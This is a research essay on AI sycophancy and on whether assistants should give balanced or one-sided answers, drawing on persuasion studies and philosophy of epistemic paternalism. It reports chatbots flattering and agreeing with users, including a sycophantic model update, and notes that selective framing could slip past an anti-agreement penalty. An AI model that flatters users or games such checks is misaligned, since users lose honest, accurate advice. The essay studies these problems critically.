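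Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when user ratings looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to change training and the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation.

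### Training and prompting against agreement

The most direct method is to penalise agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that developers can stop preference training from increasing sycophancy, with the least disturbance to everything else, by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be d, and the model would go back to endorsing the belief 30 per cent of the time. The rate would not fall further, because the penalty removes only the sycophancy that preference training added. If Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy starts, most of it would remain.

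Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The method also needs software that can recognise agreement, but they point out that an answer can support a view through selective framing, which is hard to tell apart from neutrality. An assistant that told the tenant only true things about displaced families might avoid the penalty.

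Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models with a reward split into five parts, including resistance to pressure, consistency and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user hints at an answer, a kind of pressure not used in the training.

Prompting a model to be less sycophantic costs less than retraining it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking the models to consider how they would have answered if the user had assumed the opposite reduced sycophancy almost to zero. Much the same prompt worked on people in Leung and Urminsky's caffeine experiment. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares several methods on three models, and the best single method cut sycophancy by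 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions.

An assistant's memory of its user may need its own safeguards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recommends safeguards for stored personal information, along with audits of the preference data and the rules automated judges use to grade answers.

A model can also become too resistant to changing its answers. If the tenant produces new figures on house-building in her city, the assistant should take them into account. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that efforts to reduce sycophancy can damage a model's ability to do this. Bhalla and Gligorić report that models given their prompt still responded to genuine evidence.

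All of these tests score what models write, so they can't show whether users' beliefs would change. The best evidence on beliefs comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 decisions, where the ordinary chatbot brought opposing camps closer but the more supportive one didn't. They didn't test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Less agreement might also keep people's later questions broader, since people asked more one-sided questions when Sharma and colleagues' system agreed with them.

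### Broader answers to narrow questions

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) shows that a question's wording can substantially change how accurately models answer it. Kim and Torr reworded factual questions to lean one way or the other, asking, for example, what evidence supports the view that small doses of the flavouring MSG are harmful, or what evidence challenges it. Their remedy combines the answers of several versions of one model, each pushed by a different amount along the direction of the slant.

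They accept that a slanted answer is fine for someone who wants only the alleged harms of MSG, but not for someone deciding whether to keep using it. Both people might type the same words, so an assistant that gives balanced answers by default has to guess which one is asking. A wrong guess seems to do little harm, since users found Leung and Urminsky's broad chatbot about as useful as the narrow one.

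Other researchers have shown users several viewpoints separately instead of combining them in a single answer. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four supported the mainstream scientific view and four opposed it, including two that alleged a secret plot. Users chose at least four headlines and read a summary of each article.

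The first study compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who didn't. The believers trusted the chatbot more (5.48 against 4.39 on a seven-point scale), though Dubey and colleagues had expected them to trust it less. The groups chose similar articles, and the mainstream view made up 55 per cent of the believers' choices and 57 per cent of the others'. A second study sorted 58 people by their belief in climate conspiracies, and Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that the believers again trusted the chatbot more.

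This is an encouraging sign that people would accept a balanced tool, but Dubey and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's views on climate change moved, and no group used a one-sided chatbot. They also told participants in the instructions that such chatbots offer a balanced selection, which may have raised participants' trust. They excluded people who read fewer than four articles, who may have liked the chatbot least. In the first study, the two groups hardly differed in their belief that humans cause global warming, so their similar choices don't show that people will read what they disagree with.

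In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an eye-tracker to see what people read. Forty students explored topics such as abortion and universal basic income with two tools. One was a search engine that listed arguments for and against side by side. In the other, GPT-4 played several characters who debated the topic, and users could choose or edit the characters.

Students spent 54 per cent of their reading time on opposing arguments with the search tool and 52 per cent in the debates, adjusted for the number of characters on each side. Their opinions shifted slightly away from their starting positions with both tools, and neither tool did reliably better. But students picked about one fewer character who opposed their view than who agreed with it. The reading figures also exclude sessions in which a student chose characters from only one side, so they overstate how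 evenly students read the debates.

Both of Shi and colleagues' tools were balanced, so the experiment can't show how balanced answers compare with one-sided ones. It does suggest that a balanced default should put both sides on the page, because people read the other side when it was already there, and some avoided it when they could choose who spoke. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, propose showing users several AI characters at once to counter the narrowing effect of a single voice. They also call for more tests with real users, and Shi and colleagues' results are a reason to run those tests before adopting the idea.

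### Adding the other side to a page she requested

The tenant already knows the page is one-sided, so a general warning would give her no new information. A specific caveat may do more, as the question about missing arguments did for the students in Brenner and colleagues' study. The assistant could end her page by naming the objection about housing supply and asking how she would answer it. It could also attach objections to particular claims, as *ArguMentor* does by highlighting claims in an opinion piece and generating counter-arguments to them.

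If she accepted an offer to read the landlords' case, it would probably affect her opinion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to AI models about 707 political positions. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position, whether or not the participant already leaned towards it. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

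Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points towards the position it argued for, and a conversation with the model moved them 2.9 points further. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, so the assistant wouldn't need to know much about the tenant to write a persuasive counter-argument.

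These participants received an argument whether or not they wanted one, but the tenant can ignore an offer to see the counter-case. If one in five users opened it and reacted as the participants did to the 200-word message, the average shift across all users would be about 1.2 points. The users who opened it might also be the most open-minded, who need it least.

Walter tested a more forceful approach. In his first experiment, 811 Americans with a view on military support for Ukraine talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One group's chatbot tried to move them to the middle of a seven-point scale, which meant keeping support at its current level, using different arguments for conservatives and liberals. Walter calls the other group's chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and more confident, so it was closer to a sycophantic one.

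The persuading chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the validating one did. It also narrowed the average gap between liberals and conservatives by 15 per cent, from 1.86 points to 1.58. The gap didn't change among people who talked to the validating chatbot, so this is another case in which brief validation didn't drive people apart. Most people who talked to either chatbot didn't change their answer at all.

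Walter's chatbot shows that opposing arguments can moderate opinions, but it isn't a model for balanced answers by default, because it gave each person only the arguments for moving towards the middle. That evidence was as filtered as the evidence on the tenant's page.

### What the remedies cost

A balanced answer can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. The woman in the earlier example thinks it 60 per cent likely that rent control would help tenants in her city. If seven of the ten considerations favour it and three don't, seeing all ten should raise her belief to 90 per cent. An answer with three points on each side would instead lower it to 50 per cent if she took those six for a fair sample. She would get the same answer if the ten considerations were evenly split.

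Dubey told Dolan that her own chatbot risks creating a "false equivalence" by giving fringe views the same weight as the scientific consensus. She said the feature that made it appealing could end up legitimising misinformation. The researchers suspect that conspiracy believers trusted the chatbot because it gave their side equal weight.

Some evidence suggests that two-sided formats needn't confuse people about facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people, including those with strong prior beliefs, judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after watching two AI models debate them than after consulting a single AI adviser. But debaters can attack each other's weak arguments, which a plain list of pros and cons doesn't do. A safer default is to give each view space in proportion to its evidence, as OpenAI's rules require, though the assistant then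 has to judge the evidence correctly.

Longer answers seem to be a smaller problem. Leung and Urminsky's two chatbots wrote answers of similar length, so the balanced one covered both sides by saying less about each. Length may matter more in extended exchanges. Students who knew a topic well told Shi and colleagues that they lost interest in the opposing side when later rounds of debate added little new.

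Companies may worry more about losing users to a more agreeable product. The people who tried OpenAI's flawed update liked it, and Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found no preference for extra sycophancy beyond the usual amount. These ratings and stated intentions are weak evidence of how many people would actually leave.

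Open disagreement reduces trust. Walter's participants trusted and enjoyed the persuading chatbot less than the validating one, although they learned more from it. Lower trust could make the remedy less effective, because people in his second experiment were more likely to change their minds if they trusted the source. The balanced chatbots in the other studies did not have this problem, perhaps because they showed users the other side without trying to change their minds.

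| Remedy | Step it changes | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | Agreement that the assistant supplies unasked | Conlon and Schwardmann: extra sycophancy cancelled the convergence that an ordinary chatbot produced | A model may resist good reasons to change its answer |
| Balanced default | Answers to narrow queries | Leung and Urminsky: broader answers shifted beliefs and seemed just as useful | False balance where the evidence is lopsided |
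| Caveat that names the missing side | How much a requested argument persuades | Brenner and colleagues: one question cut the bias by more than half | Readers may skip it |
| Offer of a counter-case | What the user reads after a one-sided request | Hackenburg and colleagues: a 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 points | It reaches only those who accept |
| Chatbot that argues for the middle | The belief itself | Walter: opinions ended 0.39 points closer to the midpoint | Less trust, and the middle may be wrong |

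## Should users be free to get a one-sided argument when they ask for one?

A company could decide that it isn't responsible for any of these remedies and have its assistant write the tenant's page exactly as she asked, with nothing added. Whether that would be right depends both on how one-sided pages affect people and on who is entitled to decide what she reads.

### The case for doing as the user asks

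The argument for leaving the choice to users has three premises. Adults may decide for themselves what to read, however slanted it is. Someone who asks for one side knows they will get only one side. The company behind the assistant has no special authority over contested questions such as rent control. If all three are true, the assistant should write the one-sided argument.

Three people might ask an AI assistant about rent control. A university student asks for a speech in favour of it because her debating society has given her that side. A tenant asks, "How does rent control protect tenants?" and thinks the question is neutral. The tenant's brother has asked for arguments in favour of rent control several times a week for a year, and has never asked for anything else.

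The argument works well for the student. She chose the task and said what she wanted, and a balanced essay would be useless to her on the night.

It works badly for the tenant, because she doesn't know she has asked for one side. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, asks what a person has to consent to, and gives the example of a student who never agreed to a library book being written but did choose to read it. By typing her question, the tenant likewise chose to read an answer, but she didn't choose to leave out the objections. If she is like most people in Leung and Urminsky's studies, she isn't looking for confirmation, and a broader answer would respect her choice better than a narrow one.

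The brother's case is harder to judge. He chooses each page knowing that it is slanted, but he may never have decided to spend a year reading only one side. Still, adults are usually free to form habits too, and a loyal reader of a party newspaper reads similarly one-sided material.

The premise about authority bears on all three. Croce observes in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to who is entitled to interfere with other people's thinking. A company that trains language models is not obviously the right judge of housing policy. There is also evidence that companies don't reliably find the political middle. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were more popular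 with liberals than with conservatives, and only Grok's were about equally popular with both.

But this doesn't show that the company should give the tenant a narrow answer, because in doing so it would also be deciding how much of the subject she should see.

### What Mill's argument covers

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a further reason to allow strong advocacy. He thought people should hear opponents' arguments in their most persuasive form and "from persons who actually believe them", not just from their own teachers with the refutations attached. A balanced answer that gives the landlords one calm paragraph falls well short of this, so a tenant who wants to feel the force of their case has to be able to ask for a one-sided argument.

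An assistant has no property at stake, so it is only a substitute for a real landlord. Mill accepted substitutes where real opponents didn't exist, and said that people should then imagine opponents and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. Since real landlords do exist, he would presumably have wanted the tenant to talk to one.

Mill's argument supports asking for the other side's case, but counts against reading only one's own side over a long period. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", he wrote, because on disputed subjects about three-quarters of the arguments for an opinion consist of answering the case for a different one. By that standard, a page on displaced families that never mentions housing supply is poor advocacy as well as one-sided reading, because it leaves the student unprepared if her opponent opens with housing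 supply. Mill recommended following Cicero, who studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own.

Mill also complained that 99 in 100 educated people, including people who could argue fluently for their opinions, had never put themselves in the position of those who disagreed with them. After a year of reading pages that argue for rent control, the brother might well never have put himself in the position of someone who opposes it.

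A company might try to help the student but not the brother by asking users why they want a one-sided page. Mill described a similar arrangement in the Catholic Church, which let clergy read heretical books to answer them but required lay people to get special permission. He objected that the Church recognised the value of knowing the other side's case but denied that knowledge to almost everyone. Users could also easily get round the company's question, since the brother could say he had a debate to prepare for.

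### Advocates need critics

Many institutions depend on people who argue only one side. Lawyers argue for their own clients in court, and scholars defend their theories while rivals attack them. Each speaker doesn't need to be balanced if the audience hears them all.

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) offer a psychological explanation of why one-sided argument can work. They propose, in what is known as the argumentative theory of reasoning, that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. People usually think of it as a way to improve their own knowledge and decisions, yet it often leads to poor decisions. If the theory is right, we should expect people to favour their own side when they build a case.

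The remedy is for someone else to examine the case. In a later review, Mercier argues that people are biased and undemanding when they produce arguments but stricter when they evaluate other people's. More debate and conflict therefore lead to better conclusions, because people spend more of their effort evaluating arguments. Mercier and Landemore apply this to democracy. They expect groups with diverse opinions to reason better than individuals, and anyone reasoning alone to show a strong confirmation bias.

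The student's opponent will stand up and challenge her speech, but no one will challenge the brother's pages if he reads them alone. The tenant won't have anyone to challenge her answer either, and she doesn't know that it needs challenging.

In principle, a reader like the tenant can be the critic, because the assistant wrote the argument and Mercier says people are good at evaluating others' work. But people look for faults mainly in arguments they dislike, and she will probably like this one. The argumentative theory therefore supports letting people write and request one-sided arguments, but it is less reassuring about what they read in private.

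The theory also has critics. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but says that people came to use it for reflection and important decisions as well. For example, a tenant deciding alone how to vote on rent control has to weigh both sides herself rather than leave the other side to an opponent.

An assistant could supply the missing criticism. *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, a 2025 proposal, calls current language models inadequate for supporting argument. It recommends designing them around relevance, responsibility and freedom, and having them argue with their users so that people think critically themselves instead of leaving that to the model. Such an assistant could write the brother's page and then criticize it. But he would have to tolerate the criticism, and the assistant would have to maintain its position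 better than the chatbots that conceded in Jiang and colleagues' debates.

### Interfering for the reader's own good

Paternalism means limiting people's choices without their consent for their own good, and epistemic paternalism does this to improve what they believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the subject in 1991. His central example was a judge who withholds evidence from jurors because they would probably give it the wrong weight. According to Jackson, Goldman also pointed out that health classes don't give equal time to drug pushers.

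Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, explains why voluntary help may not be enough. People overestimate their own reasoning, so they recognize that others need advice and aids but not that they do too. The brother might recommend a "show me the other side" button to his landlord but never press it himself. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that it is sometimes right to interfere with how people inquire into a question.

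A balanced default adds evidence, unlike Goldman's judge, who keeps it out. Jackson notes that adding evidence can be paternalistic too, as when a doctor tells a patient about a condition the patient has chosen not to know about. But interference comes in degrees. A talkative neighbour who shares a fact nobody asked for interferes only mildly, and Jackson doubts that this counts as paternalism at all. Leaving out facts to steer someone is more serious, and lying and threats are worse still.

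A sentence on housing supply at the end of the tenant's page is about as intrusive as the talkative neighbour. Secretly weakening the student's speech so that it doesn't persuade her would be much closer to manipulation. Even refusing to write it would be better, since she would know to look elsewhere.

As Jackson describes Ahlstrom-Vij's view, a likely improvement in belief justifies interfering only if the other relevant reasons, such as moral and practical ones, also permit it. Interfering with the student's speech would fail this test, because it would spoil her debate and probably wouldn't teach her anything she won't hear from her opponent. A broader answer for the tenant would pass easily, because it would inform her and take her only a few seconds to read. If she wanted to understand rent control in the first place, it hardly counts as interference.

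The brother stands to benefit most from paternalism, but the company knows too little about him to do it well. A judge can control what jurors hear because they hear the whole case in one courtroom, whereas an assistant sees only what the brother types. He may sit on a housing committee and listen to landlords every week, in which case he already knows the other side's arguments and is using the assistant to prepare his replies. He may also know something about local landlords that makes a standard objection misleading in his town.

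The company's motives matter as well. Jackson points out that, in practice, people who interfere with what others learn rarely do so only to improve their beliefs. A judge who withholds evidence from a jury, for example, mainly wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent. A company might add a landlords' paragraph to avoid political complaints or to keep a government contract. The paragraph could still be accurate, but users would have less reason to assume the company added it for their benefit.

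### The request and the considered wish

A less intrusive argument is that people have more than one wish, and the assistant should serve the one they would stand by on reflection. In a Google paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that satisfying someone's curiosity quickly can get in the way of the deeper understanding they also want. Instead of offering to turn a user's notes into a finished essay, an assistant could ask what the user thinks of the structure, provided the user wants that kind of help.

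User ratings are a poor guide to which wish matters more. Ghosh and colleagues cite research on conversations that could push people towards false beliefs or acting against their own values. Users rated these conversations higher than ordinary helpful ones.

On the other hand, it is easy to credit people with a considered wish they have never expressed. Oleg Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that a person might be searching to win an argument with a friend. If so, ending up with the same belief isn't a failure, because the person never aimed to change it. He warned against blaming a technology for failing to produce an outcome that the researchers wanted and the user didn't.

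Instead of guessing what the brother wants, an assistant could mention after his twentieth request that it has only ever written one side, ask whether he would like the other side now and then, and remember his answer. If he says no, he has made a decision about the habit, which none of his separate requests required. The same question would only irritate the student, who has asked once and for an obvious purpose.

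### Private choices and a divided public

Suppose tenants read only pages for rent control and landlords read only pages against it. Each page may do its reader little harm, but the local council then has to settle a dispute between two groups who don't know each other's reasons. Marchal and colleagues describe this kind of problem as a tension between an individual's preferences and the "epistemic health" of society.

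A company that limited one-sided arguments to protect other people wouldn't be acting paternalistically, and a user couldn't object that his beliefs are his own business. But the company would need evidence of harm to others, and studies haven't clearly shown that ordinary assistants make people more divided.

The danger of one-sided reading also depends on whether people simply haven't heard the other side or have learned to distrust it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen calls the first case an epistemic bubble, where other voices are missing, often by accident, and the second an echo chamber, where members have learned to regard outsiders as unreliable or dishonest. New information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber if members expect outsiders to lie.

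Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking at an American pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captives and surrendered. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread decided that he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy.

The tenant is at most in a bubble, and one paragraph on housing supply might get her out of it. That paragraph would not help someone who believes the assistant's maker is colluding with property developers.

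Assistants could therefore be free to argue any side forcefully while taking more care about attacking the other side's honesty. A page on displaced families already leaves out the critics of rent control. If it also says they are all paid by landlords, the brother will be primed to dismiss them when he meets them. A complete ban on such attacks would go too far, since some sources deserve distrust. Nguyen points out that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have been right to distrust most of the people around them.

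The distinction also limits what browsing records can show. Nguyen objects to studies that dismiss echo chambers on the grounds that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same websites. The same objection applies to the overlapping news diets that Guess measured, because two people can read the same page without both believing it.

Nguyen's advice about agreement applies especially to the brother. If someone trusts a group of people because they all favour the Paleo diet, their agreement about the diet should count for little, because it is the reason they were chosen. Suppose the brother's assistant has written 200 pages in favour of rent control because he asked for that each time. If he feels surer with every page because they all support the same side, he is also relying on agreement that he selected.

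### A default that users can change

A balanced default that users can switch off is a compromise between these arguments. Marchal and colleagues suggest a few limits that no user can lift, such as a ban on inciting violence. Beyond those, the assistant would add wider context by default but leave control with the user. Urminsky proposes something similar for search, a "Broaden my results" button. He wants the default to be easy to change because people tend to do whatever takes the least effort. Even if few people pressed the button, it would remind users that the results reflect someone's choices.

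The student can get her speech with a single instruction. The tenant gets an answer that covers housing supply, and can ask for less. The default has little effect on the brother, because each of his requests overrides it. He would get the other side only if the assistant offered it.

Ratings collected by Stray and colleagues suggest that most people would tolerate balanced answers. The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared GPT's default answer with three others they had prompted it to write.

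| Type of answer | Approval on the liberal side | Approval on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Argued the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Argued the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT's default | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Each side approved of the two-paragraph answer only about 0.06 less than an answer arguing its own case. The gap was larger on some issues. With the balanced answer, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

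The participants rated answers to questions adapted from other people's Reddit posts, so none of them had asked for one side and been given two. The student would probably be less forgiving of a two-sided answer than they were.

The main objection to this compromise is that someone still has to decide what counts as balanced. Stray and colleagues try to leave that decision to the public. They first discard any answer if another pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, they define the neutral one as the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval ratings. The two-paragraph answer met this definition on 12 of the 20 issues.

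This means the company doesn't give the verdict, but it still makes some of the decisions behind it. Stray and colleagues had to choose one survey question to define the two sides of each issue, and they had to decide to count the sides equally whatever their size. Defining the sides on rent control as tenants and landlords would leave out people who want to move to the city but can't find a flat. Stray and colleagues also limited their study to questions of value. Whether rent control reduces building is a question of fact, and both sides could approve of a wrong answer.

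In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt judge an assistant by how it changes opinions instead of by how its answers look. They use the deliberative polls behind *DeliberationBench* as their standard. They don't want companies to train models to match the polls, and they warn that a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving faulty or one-sided arguments.

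Some critics of paternalism reject the whole approach. Bryan Caplan's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* discusses a book that treats two familiar defences, that people can opt out and that some default is inevitable, as "escape routes" for paternalists. The critics are right that neither point justifies a particular default. But that is equally true of a one-sided default, such as answering the tenant's question with four paragraphs on protection and nothing else. The tenant is also less likely to change that default than a balanced one, because the answer gives her no sign that there is more to ask for.
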